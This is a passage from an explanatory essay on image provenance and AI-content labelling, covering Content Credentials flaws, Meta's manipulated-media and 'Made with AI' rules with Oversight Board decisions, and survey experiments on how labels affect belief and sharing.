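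Platforms also differ in what they show. Young and colleagues posted one AI image with valid credentials on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically, but in the team's examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the uploader declared using AI. A platform can also derive a label from the metadata, as Meta did with "Made with AI", but it then has to decide which metadata entries call for a label.

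*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring people from stripping credentials would require treating a missing credential as suspicious, and that this would work only if people attached credentials to everything, including ordinary photographs. Universal use is a long way off. Laws that require AI companies to mark their output, or forbid others to remove the marks, do little to help someone show that a photograph from an old phone is genuine. Young and colleagues worry that when people film atrocities without access to the right tools, viewers might dismiss their evidence because it lacks a credential. Respectable publishers also remove metadata, and C2PA's guidance accepts that a publisher may sometimes want to replace a picture's whole history with its own details.

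### False records from genuine cameras

On 27 August 2025, Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera, saying it wanted to protect people and businesses from falsified and manipulated images. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a valid signature for a picture taken by another camera that did not support the standard. He later got his camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, which gave the image a genuine signature but a false history. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that he could bypass the cryptography without cracking it.

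Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users by email that it would invalidate all the certificates it had loaded onto cameras since the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). This was the right response, but it meant that honest photographers could no longer use their existing credentials as proof of provenance, because the signatures alone did not distinguish their pictures from forged ones.

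Revoking the certificates didn't stop verifiers from accepting the forgery, either. The standard makes checking for revocation optional, and PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not check by default. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025 and found that, months later, Adobe's verifier still accepted the signed AI image while another tool rejected it. Neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy. The researchers reply that no system of this kind can be secure without the check, and that a published list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better than the online query C2PA allows.

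They also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and verifiers displayed the new date without warning. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location out of the data it hashes so that people can remove it for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and a C2PA-certified verifier displayed it. The date and location are bad fields to leave unprotected, because a viewer would need them to catch a false caption on a genuine photograph. The phone and version 2.3 of the specification incorporated some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

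Credentials can also stop passing validation over time. The specification describes a camera's manifest as valid indefinitely, but an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues blame such failures partly on expired certificates. They call the standard a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

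### Adding a watermark

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so Young and colleagues are not neutral, but they are frank about the standard's weaknesses. They mainly propose combining credentials with invisible watermarks. A credential can hold a detailed history but is easily stripped from a file. Watermarks survive many kinds of copying, and although they hold very little data, a verifier can use one that contains an identification number to find a stored copy of a lost manifest. The team also considered fingerprints, approximate hashes that stay the same after small changes to a picture, so that software can find near copies in a database.

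The researchers listed 60 combinations of results from the three checks, assuming the maker had used all three methods in a secure online system. Only 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of them, the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash. In the other four, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint match alone never gave high confidence, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint. These counts don't show how often the checks succeed, because some combinations are much more common than others, and the team expects most files to have no credentials for now.

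Recovering a credential by watermark has limited use because the hash has to match exactly. If a platform has compressed or resized the picture, the verifier may find the right manifest but be unable to confirm the picture with high confidence. Uploading a picture to social media, one of the most common ways to lose a credential, can therefore also prevent a full recovery. Young and colleagues would show the public only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic investigators. That would prevent some misplaced trust, but many viewers would see no result.

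The team concludes that a news photographer's ordinary camera, working offline, cannot provide high confidence, because its owner controls the device and may be able to feed false information into the signed record. Cameras would need protected hardware for signing, which some expensive models may already have. From version 2.3, a signer's certificate can reflect the device's security level, though nobody has settled how to explain these levels to the public.

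Watermarks can also reveal omissions in a signed record. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) watermarked 500 AI-generated images and signed versions of them with manifests that listed only ordinary editing. The watermark and the manifest each passed their own check despite contradicting each other. By comparing the two, the researchers classified all 3,500 test images correctly. They signed the images with their own certificate, so a verifier that checked C2PA's trust list should have flagged the signer anyway. Still, the test shows that a validly signed file can fail to disclose AI generation, and that platforms could catch some of these cases by checking both signals. Comparing them doesn't help if the watermark is missing too, and Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to defeat all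 three methods.

### Why an incomplete record can still be useful

Defenders of Content Credentials can accept most of these limits and reply that the scheme mainly serves people who want others to check their work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the presence of a manifest as evidence and its absence as uninformative. A newspaper that publishes a signed photograph can show where it came from, even if forgers publish unsigned ones. Young and colleagues go further and call a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against a claim that a real picture is fake.

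The reply is strongest when a photographer sends a file directly to someone who knows what to look for. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, adds timestamps and checks the history of pictures from two of its professional cameras. An agency can require every photographer to use such a system and question any file that arrives without a credential, but a social media platform can't impose these rules on the public. When the Associated Press reviewed Narciso Contreras's pictures, signed originals and editing records would have helped its editors find the files that needed attention more quickly, though the editors would still have had to decide whether each edit mattered.

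In another example from C2PA's guidance, a citizen journalist films civil unrest and stores her signed manifest with a group of news organisations. Years later, somebody replaces the manifest on her video and presents the video as recent. A news producer uses a watermark or fingerprint to find the earlier manifest, sees its date and rejects the claim that the video is recent. This catches a false context on genuine footage without anybody having to detect an alteration, but only if the journalist registered the video and nobody has replaced the timestamp.

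The benefit is smaller for the public, who usually see the picture after a platform has processed it. Readers may also trust a credential more than they should, which is why Golaszewski and colleagues object to promotional material that confuses provenance with authenticity. An honest publisher can reduce that risk by explaining what it checked besides the signature, such as whether the caption is true and whether the photographer staged the scene.

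## Meta's manipulated-media rule and its "Made with AI" label

A signed record of how a file was made does little for the public until a platform decides which entries to label. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has used several different criteria since 2020. Its first rule allowed a misleading edit because it was made without AI. Meta later put a "Made with AI" label on honest photographs because someone had used AI to remove specks of dust.

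### The 2020 rules at Facebook and Twitter

On 6 January 2020 Facebook, now Meta, said it would remove a video that met two conditions, which are reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020). First, the video had to be edited beyond adjustments for clarity or quality, in ways that an average person would not notice and that would likely convince someone that the subject had said words they never said. Second, it had to be the product of AI or machine learning that merged, replaced or superimposed content. Facebook exempted parody and satire, and videos edited only to omit words or change their order.

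The rule applied only to videos that met both an effect-based condition and a process-based one. The best-known manipulated video of the previous year would have met neither. It was footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, edited so that she seemed to slur her speech. The words were her own, and, as BNN Bloomberg (2020) noted, the video wasn't technically a deepfake. Facebook admitted that it had been too slow to limit the video's reach, but the new rule would not have sped up its response.

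Twitter announced a different policy a month later. Its moderators considered whether somebody had significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated the media, whether the user had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. Twitter was likely to remove a post that met all three conditions and might label one that met fewer. To decide whether the sharing was deceptive, moderators looked at whether the surrounding text could confuse people or suggested an intent to deceive. The policy therefore took account of both effect and intent, but not whether the editor had used AI.

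In March 2020 Twitter put its first "manipulated media" label on a clip posted by Dan Scavino, the White House social media director. Somebody had cut a sentence of Joe Biden's short so that he seemed to endorse Donald Trump's re-election. Facebook's rule exempted that kind of cut. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, the company kept a version of the policy but came to rely mostly on Community Notes, the volunteer system from which Chrysidis and colleagues got their misleading posts.

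### The Biden clip

In October 2022 President Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed hers above her chest, where she had told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second edit of the footage that looped the moment his hand touched her, added a sexual song lyric and called him a "sick pedophile" in the caption.

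Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta closed the report without reviewing it, and when the user appealed, a human reviewer left the post up. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not.

In February 2024 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the Biden clip up, because the clip had not been altered with AI and misrepresented Biden's actions rather than his words. The Board also thought the loop was so obvious that an average user would not mistake the clip for unaltered footage.

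The Board then criticised the rule it had just applied as incoherent and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created". The experts it consulted broadly agreed that people often alter content without AI, since most phones have editing features, and that such content is not necessarily less misleading. The method used is therefore a poor guide to harm. The Board wanted Meta to specify the harms it was trying to prevent, such as interference with voting, and to cover audio and content that falsely shows people doing things, as well as saying them, however it was made. It did not want more removals, because it does not accept that preventing people from being misled is enough by itself to justify restricting speech. If a post broke no other rule, the Board wanted Meta to label the video itself, and every identical copy, as significantly altered and potentially misleading.

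The argument is sound, though the clip is not the clearest example of it. Viewers can recognise the loop and still believe that Biden groped his granddaughter, because the contact itself was real. The Board considered whether people would think the footage was unedited, which is a narrower test than whether they would misunderstand what happened. The Pelosi video is a simpler example, since its editing was harder to see.

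### The photographers and the dust spots

Meta accepted much of this in April 2024 in *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, agreeing that labels and context were now a better response than removal. It said it would label more video, audio and images "Made with AI" when it detected "industry standard AI image indicators" or when users disclosed using AI.

These indicators are metadata that AI tools write into a file, such as a C2PA manifest or an IPTC source type. Meta's system read this metadata but did not examine what had changed in the picture. The Board had recommended warning users about significant alterations, but for most posts Meta introduced a label indicating that an AI tool had been used.

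Instagram labelled a landscape photograph by Matt Suess "Made with AI" after he used generative fill to remove one dust spot. According to Digital Camera World, Peter Yan's picture of Mount Fuji got the same label after he removed a trash can with a generative tool.

PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a test in which someone removed a tiny mark from a wall in a photograph of Istanbul's Galata Tower. Instagram applied the label when the tester used generative fill, but not when he used Photoshop's Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or Clone Stamp, though the picture looked the same. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) describes the same result a month later, when the edit was removing a speck from the sky above a beach.

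World Press Photo makes a similar distinction between the brush and generative fill, but its entrants know this beforehand, and the public learns only that an excluded entry broke the rules. Instagram showed its label to everyone who saw Suess's picture, and most people would take "Made with AI" to mean that AI had made it. The edit was trivial and had been recorded accurately, but the label's wording gave a misleading description of the whole photograph.

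Meta made both errors because it judged alterations by the tool used. It missed the misleading Biden clip because the editor used an old tool, and it labelled Suess's harmless photo because he used a new one. Meta can't fix both errors by making the label's trigger broader or narrower. Labelling every edited file would cover the Biden clip but also nearly every retouched holiday picture, while labelling only heavy use of AI would spare Suess but still miss the clip.

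### "AI info" and the labels for high-risk content

In July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", and in September it began to treat edited and fully generated pictures differently. The label appears on the post if the metadata indicate that a picture was created with AI. If they indicate only that it was modified with AI, viewers have to open the post's options menu to find out, according to Meta's help page.

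This ended the photographers' main complaint, but the new distinction still depends on how an image was made. Data Phoenix objected that using generative fill to change a picture's shape is very different from adding people who weren't there, yet the notices for both edits go in the menu. If an editor erased the police officer from the protest photograph, viewers would have to open the menu to find the notice, while the openly published AI illustration would have a visible label.

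Meta has labels based on effect. The Oversight Board's June 2025 decision, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, sets out the conditions for all three of Meta's labels.

| Label | When it applies | How Meta applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI info | Metadata show the use of AI, or the user discloses it | Automatically for still images, but only after disclosure for video and audio |
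| High Risk | There are reliable signs of digital creation or alteration, and the content is especially likely to mislead people seriously about an important public issue | Policy staff decide after a human review |
| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that somebody used AI | Policy staff decide after a human review |

The High Risk label reads "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real." It is close to what the Board recommended after the Biden case, and Meta can apply it to edits made without AI. Until at least the Board's March 2026 decision, neither High Risk label lowered a post's distribution, though users who tried to reshare a labelled post might see a warning.

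### The Board's later decisions

In the Kurdish case, a media outlet affiliated with one party posted a recording less than two weeks before a parliamentary election in October 2024. The outlet said it was a conversation between two leaders of a rival party about rigging the vote. A news organisation and another outside partner told Meta that the recording was probably fabricated, citing its stilted dialogue, its disjointed background sound and the ratings of AI detectors.

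Meta put the High Risk label on three other posts of the recording, which together had more than 1.5 million views, but not on the post in the case, which had about 200,000. It said that labelling every copy might catch posts that debunked the recording. The Board called the failure to label all copies "incoherent and unjustifiable" and required Meta to label the post. Because the High Risk label describes the recording and doesn't accuse the person posting it, it would be just as accurate on a post that exposed the recording as fake.

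In the next case, a user shared real footage of a protest in Serbia with the word "Netherland" and chants of "Duterte" added, after the March 2025 arrest of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. In *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, published that November, the Oversight Board agreed that Meta could leave the video up but said it should have carried a High Risk label.

The added sound and text brought the video within the rule. If the user had posted the untouched footage under a false caption, the rule would not have applied, because it covers only digitally created or altered content. Outside the United States, such a post can go to independent fact-checkers. Even Meta's harm labels therefore depend first on how the content was made, and they leave out authentic pictures with false captions, the largest group of misleading images on X.

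The Board also recommended that Meta explain its labels to the public. In its February 2026 reply under *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), Meta declined because it considered the existing description comprehensive. It promised to give its staff more guidance on what counts as a matter of "public importance".

In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings that a Facebook page had presented as live footage from Haifa during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. The Board said the video should have had a High Risk AI label. It criticised Meta for relying on users to disclose AI video, since a page posing as a news source was unlikely to reveal its own deception.

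In September 2026 the Board considered a video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to excuse rape by refugees. Meta had decided against a label because the video seemed "intended for comedic effect", according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), and so was unlikely to deceive. This reasoning is weak because it infers the effect from the supposed intent, and people can believe a joke they see out of context. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) argued in a comment on a Hungarian case that satirical intent should not exempt AI-generated content from labelling.

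The Board ordered Meta to remove the councillor's video as hate speech because of its allegations about refugees. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that the Board also ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner. Meta had defended leaving the deepfake up partly on the grounds that its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery did not cover a person's actions or conduct (Meta, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*, 2026). The Board had objected to a similar distinction between false words and false actions in the Biden case two and a half years earlier.

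### The rule since December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that users must label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately and added still images to an existing disclosure requirement for realistic video and audio. If Meta detects an unlabelled post, it limits the post's reach and notifies the user, who can add the label or request a review. If an account repeatedly breaks the rule, Meta will stop recommending it to new audiences.

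Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, adds that the rule exempts obviously unreal content and minimally edited images. The use of AI still triggers the rule, but both exemptions depend on what a viewer would see. The table applies Meta's rules to four of the examples.

| Example | 2020 removal rule | "Made with AI" label, 2024 | December 2026 rule | High Risk labels |
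|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped Biden clip, no AI | No | No | No | Only if staff found a particularly high risk of deception |
| Suess's landscape, dust spot removed with generative fill | No, it covered only video | Yes | No, the edit is minimal | No |
| AI video of Haifa | No, nobody's words were faked | Only if the user disclosed it | Yes, if Meta detects it | Yes, according to the Board |
| Serbian protest with added chants | No | No, unless the user disclosed AI sound | No, unless AI made the sound | Yes, according to the Board |

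The new rule corrects the mistake about Suess and leaves the Biden clip to the policy staff. It also makes false detections more harmful. A wrong "Made with AI" label embarrassed a photographer, but a wrong finding of undisclosed AI now reduces a user's audience until Meta has reviewed the post. If High Risk labels still do not reduce reach, a fake that Meta has labelled as dangerously deceptive can also reach more people than a harmless AI landscape whose maker forgot to disclose it.

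Six days later the Board ruled on an AI-generated video of a Buddhist monk asking for support on a real peace march across the southern United States. The page that posted it called itself an "AI narrator", and its caption linked to a page selling subscriptions. In the Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), a majority accepted the disclaimers on the two pages and let the video stay. A minority saw an intent to deceive, because the monk said "we" as if he were marching and viewers had to click through to learn that he wasn't real. The Board found that the video should have had an AI info label, and said again that the labelling rules were unclear. The label would have told viewers what they most needed to know, that the video was AI-generated, even though the members disagreed about the motive.

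### What judging by harm costs a platform

Software can read a metadata entry in a moment at upload, but judging harm requires people. Only Meta's policy teams may apply a High Risk label, and they see only what somebody escalates to them. Six users reported the Haifa video nine times, but no moderator reviewed it. A classifier sent it to independent fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never reached it because Meta flags more potential misinformation than they can check. The video passed 700,000 views. The policy staff looked at it only after the Board had taken the case, and they decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

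Meta can't review every post, so it relies heavily on how far a post is likely to spread when choosing which ones to review. Its system flagged the Kurdish recording for early review, then dropped it because its "virality" was too low. The album containing the fake of the Scottish councillor had just over 5,000 views, which is few by Facebook's standards but could matter a good deal to a local politician.

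Judging harm also requires local knowledge. Meta had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers available during the Iraqi election and no fact-checkers in Iran during the war. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with user notes.

A platform also cannot always reuse an earlier judgment. Philippine fact-checkers had already rated several versions of the Serbian footage false, but Meta did not apply those ratings to the post in the Board's case because the song or the captions differed. Meta reasoned that small changes of wording can make a false claim true. The Board replied that people who run disinformation campaigns make small changes to escape such matching. With looser matching, Meta would catch more copies but also penalize more posts that merely resemble them.

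The Board's members had months, outside research and Meta's answers to their questions, and they still disagreed about the councillor's video. Leaving the hate-speech rules aside, a majority favoured a High Risk AI label, one minority preferred the AI info label, and another would have removed the video. Moderators who have to decide quickly will be even less consistent, especially while Meta keeps its fuller account of "public importance" for internal use. The EFCSN wants Meta to label content whenever it poses a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. That would catch more deception but send many more doubtful cases to the same moderators.

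In March 2026 the Board recommended using both kinds of label. It asked Meta to write a separate standard for AI-generated content, to display Content Credentials wherever they exist, and to apply High Risk labels much more often. This is consistent with its 2024 criticism of method-based rules, which objected to removing content because of how it was made. A neutral label about origin is much less restrictive than removal, provided that readers don't take it as an accusation. The arrangement still depends on detecting AI content, and Instagram missed most of the test images in Indicator's audit. The Board warned in the Biden decision that labelling a small share of posts could make the rest look trustworthy.

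Judging intent is somewhat easier if a platform looks at accounts as well as posts. When the Board asked who ran the Haifa page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one of them for misrepresenting its identity to deceive others or evade enforcement and another for engagement abuse, the artificial inflation of a post's popularity. The page had 161,000 followers and had been eligible to earn money from them. A platform has records of who runs an account and how it is used, much as Rice University had Ariel Fernández's emails, and these records are better evidence of intent than anything in a video. But a platform that acts on such a finding removes every post on the page, so a mistake silences the publisher completely.

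## Experiments on what labels should say

Photographers persuaded Meta to replace "Made with AI" with "AI info", but they could only guess how viewers would read either label. Researchers have been testing how people read such labels since 2023 by showing them posts with different labels and comparing their answers. In the policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) argued that a platform should decide what it wants a label to achieve before choosing between process labels and harm labels, which they called impact-based.

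A label's goal affects both its wording and how widely platforms should distribute the post. The researchers recommend neutral language for process labels and advise platforms not to reduce the reach of posts that carry them, since many will be harmless. For misleading content, they suggest negative wording and perhaps less reach.

Process labels are easier for platforms to apply, and the brief suggests that they may also work better with viewers who distrust fact-checkers, because these viewers may accept a neutral statement about a tool. This assumes that viewers read the statement as neutral, and the experiments suggest that many do not.

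### Which words suggest AI and which suggest deception

In 2023 Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. They gave each person one of nine terms, along with descriptions of 20 types of content, and asked which types the term fitted. Eastwood reports the answers in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*

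| Term | What people applied it to |
|---|---|
| "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool", "AI manipulated" | Content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading |
| "Deepfake", "manipulated" | Misleading content, whether or not somebody used AI |
| "Edited", "synthetic", "not real" | Neither group in particular |
| "Artificial" | Depended on the language: Chinese speakers associated it with human involvement, and the others with automation |

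Adding "AI" to the label "manipulated" changed its meaning almost completely. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that mentioning AI may lead people to think about the tool and ignore everything else about the content. A platform that wants to warn viewers about a deceptive video would therefore do better to leave "AI" out of the label.

"Manipulated" and "deepfake" also suggest a motive. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) interpret the survey as showing that people consider such content intentionally misleading. A platform that calls a video "manipulated" may therefore seem to accuse its maker of deceit when it has established only that somebody changed the footage. The Journal of Cell Biology has the same problem when it calls an edit "fraudulent" without looking into motive.

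Michigan and Florida have chosen different wording for labels on political advertisements. Michigan's label, required only on deceptive videos, uses "manipulated" and says that the video "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". Florida's says only that generative AI was used to make all or part of it. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen, a researcher who tested both labels, reports clear evidence that the wording matters. If the labels hurt the candidates who use them, campaigns have a reason not to disclose AI use.

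Participants in the five-country survey judged written descriptions rather than real posts, so their answers show what the terms mean to them but not how a label changes their response to a picture. They did say that either kind of label would make them less confident that the events had happened.

### Belief and sharing

In October and December 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. One post claimed that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while under arrest in New York, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. A control group saw no label, and everyone else saw one in a small banner under the image.

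People first rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then completed unrelated tasks, such as logic puzzles or questions about their values, before rating how much they believed the claim. Any measured effect on belief therefore lasted through at least a short distraction.

The October experiment used 14 posts and four labels modelled on ones that platforms already had. The December experiment used 29 posts. Each label could state that AI had generated the image or that somebody had edited or digitally altered it, warn that the image "could mislead people", or combine the warning with either statement.

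The table shows how much the labels lowered belief in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A drop of 0.25 moves an average viewer to about the 40th percentile of those who saw no label. The approximate figures are calculated from the averages the researchers report for each part of the December labels.

| Experiment | Label | What it stated | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
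| October | AI-Generated | AI generated the media | 0.14 |
| October | False | Independent fact-checkers had reviewed the media | 0.23 |
| October | Manipulated | Somebody had altered, manipulated or fabricated the media | 0.27 |
| December | Altered | Somebody had edited or digitally altered the image | About 0.17 |
| December | Misleading | The image could mislead people | About 0.21 |
| December | AI-Generated | AI generated the image | About 0.23 |
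| December | Misleading/Altered | Both statements | 0.28 |
| December | Misleading/AI-Generated | Both statements | 0.34 |

Every label lowered belief, but the results only weakly support the claim that harm labels lower it more. In October, "Manipulated" lowered belief more than "AI-Generated" by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, but "False" did not. In December, "AI-Generated" and "Misleading" had much the same effect. Combining them lowered belief the most, though by less than the sum of their separate effects (about 0.44).

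The labels affected sharing differently. In October, "AI-Generated" lowered people's willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect, while all three labels that did not mention AI reduced it. One of these, "Artificial", said only that the content was artificial and that somebody had edited or digitally altered it, so a label could reduce sharing by describing process without mentioning harm. In December, "AI-Generated" again had no clear effect on sharing. The other labels had smaller effects than in October, and many were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The evidence that stronger wording discourages sharing therefore comes mostly from October.

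People who doubt a post may still share it because it is funny or concerns something they care about. A process label that doesn't change how much people share may be working as it should, since platforms also put such labels on harmless posts. For misinformation, the researchers think a harm label or a combined label may be more suitable.

When the researchers asked people what they had learned from the December labels, people rated "AI-Generated" 0.65 standard deviations above "Misleading" for explaining how the content was made. More surprisingly, they also rated it 0.21 standard deviations higher for showing whether the content was true. They had judged truth from a label about the tool, and they were right only because every post in the experiment was misleading.

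Some people said they had missed the banner. The Dais' *Human or AI*, a Canadian survey experiment with a mock Facebook feed, found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, while full-screen labels worked better. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) assigned 911 people to one of ten label designs or a control group. The labels changed whether people thought AI had made a post, but not how willing they were to engage with it. Size may matter as much as wording, but a larger label also does more harm when a platform misapplies it. For example, a full-screen notice would have hidden Matt Suess's whole landscape because of one dust spot.

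Wittenberg and colleagues disclose that Rand has received research funding from Google and Meta and that Wittenberg went to work for Meta after the research. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes selective reporting harder.

### True posts with labels and false posts without them

All of those posts were misleading, so people were right to distrust the labelled images. But platforms also put AI labels on accurate posts. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. They assumed that AI had done all the work, as viewers of Instagram's "Made with AI" label may also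 have done, but they didn't take the label to mean "false".

The reaction may depend on the country. Altay and Gilardi point out that in an earlier survey, Americans said they would feel negatively about people who posted AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively.

In April 2025 Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran a similar test with images on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Everyone saw the same 24 posts and judged whether each claim was true. The posts paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images, six for each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the last group saw posts of which a third had the wrong label or wrongly lacked one. The table compares people who saw labels with those who did not.

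| Claim | Image | Example | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | A mob of migrants stormed a hospital in Birmingham | People believed it less |
| True | AI-generated | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | People believed it less |
| False | Human-made | Somebody saw an unknown species in Chernobyl | People believed it more |
| True | Human-made | People tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No clear difference |

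Labels made people slightly more likely to judge false claims with AI images correctly (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). But they made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. On a measure of this ability, where zero means guessing, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues had hoped that labels might prompt people to think harder about every claim, but people seem to have relied on the labels for the answer, and they kept doing so when some of the labels were wrong. The researchers note a similar finding by Feng and colleagues, who saw people confuse the reliability of signed provenance records with the reliability of the media.

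The design may exaggerate the harm. Half of the AI images accompanied true claims, so the label did not indicate whether a claim was true. On a platform where AI images mostly accompany false claims, readers who treated the label as a sign of falsehood would be right more often. The researchers also found too few true posts with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they wrote true captions for images that had originally accompanied false ones.

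The increase in belief in false claims shown with human-made images is more worrying. Real photographs with misleading captions were the largest group of misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues found on X. The lack of an AI label on such photographs may reassure viewers, as Germani and Spitale feared.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan measured this reassurance among 877 Instagram users in Germany, also in April 2025. Each person saw twelve posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with genuine news photographs, and rated whether the events had really happened. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

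The two labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. The smaller text under "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the media, so the experiment compared a process label with a combined one. The similar effects are therefore not further evidence that process and harm labels work equally well. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as belief in labelled images fell.

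The rise was clear for the genuine news photographs, where more trust is a good thing, but too small to detect for the unlabelled AI images. The sample was too small to show whether the two differed. It also included few older people, who may need labels most because they tended to believe the images more. Only 2.3% of participants were 55 or older, compared with about 13% of German Instagram users.

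On these figures, five unlabelled images together gain about as much belief as one labelled image loses, so the value of labels depends on what else people see. *Drowning in AI Slop* reports that platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in a sample of posts. That leaves about two unlabelled deepfakes for each labelled one, so the labels would still do more good than harm. But among the flagged posts on X, authentic pictures in a false context outnumbered AI-generated images by almost four to one. If those pictures gained as much belief as the genuine ones in the German experiment, labels would do more harm than good. This estimate is rough because nobody in that experiment saw a miscaptioned photograph, and it leaves out the benefit of greater trust in true pictures.

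The Debrief describes an experiment, published in the Journal of Science Communication, in which more than 400 people judged science posts. An AI label made accurate posts seem less credible, as in the other studies, but made false ones seem more credible. One experiment doesn't outweigh the rest, but it is a reason not to assume that AI labels always make people more sceptical.

### Viewers who believe the warning

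A label can also fail after viewers have read and accepted it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own videos so that nobody had seen them before. Their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, used what looked like secret footage from a bar, in which a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some people first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

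The table gives the average ratings in the second experiment, which also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real footage of an actor confessing | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Control, with the confession drowned out | −0.29 | Not tested | Not tested |

The specific warning removed about three-fifths of the deepfake's influence, compared with the control group. The rest persisted even among people who said they believed the warning. The general warning lowered the ratings for the deepfake almost as much, but it also made people less sure about the real confession, which would help an official who really had taken a bribe.

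The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a video in which a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat. Viewers who had read that the video was a deepfake still leaned towards believing that somebody had seen her eat a burger, with an average rating of 1.04.

The researchers invented Carter and his bribe, which makes the result harder to interpret. Viewers may have treated the video as the only clue in a puzzle, or assumed that a story about a confession probably involved a guilty man. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule out these explanations.

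Other work suggests the effect isn't only a product of their method. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and fact-checks did not undo all the damage. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a video of a supposed witness accusing someone else of a crime. Adding an attack on the witness's credibility to the deepfake warning did not make the warning more effective.

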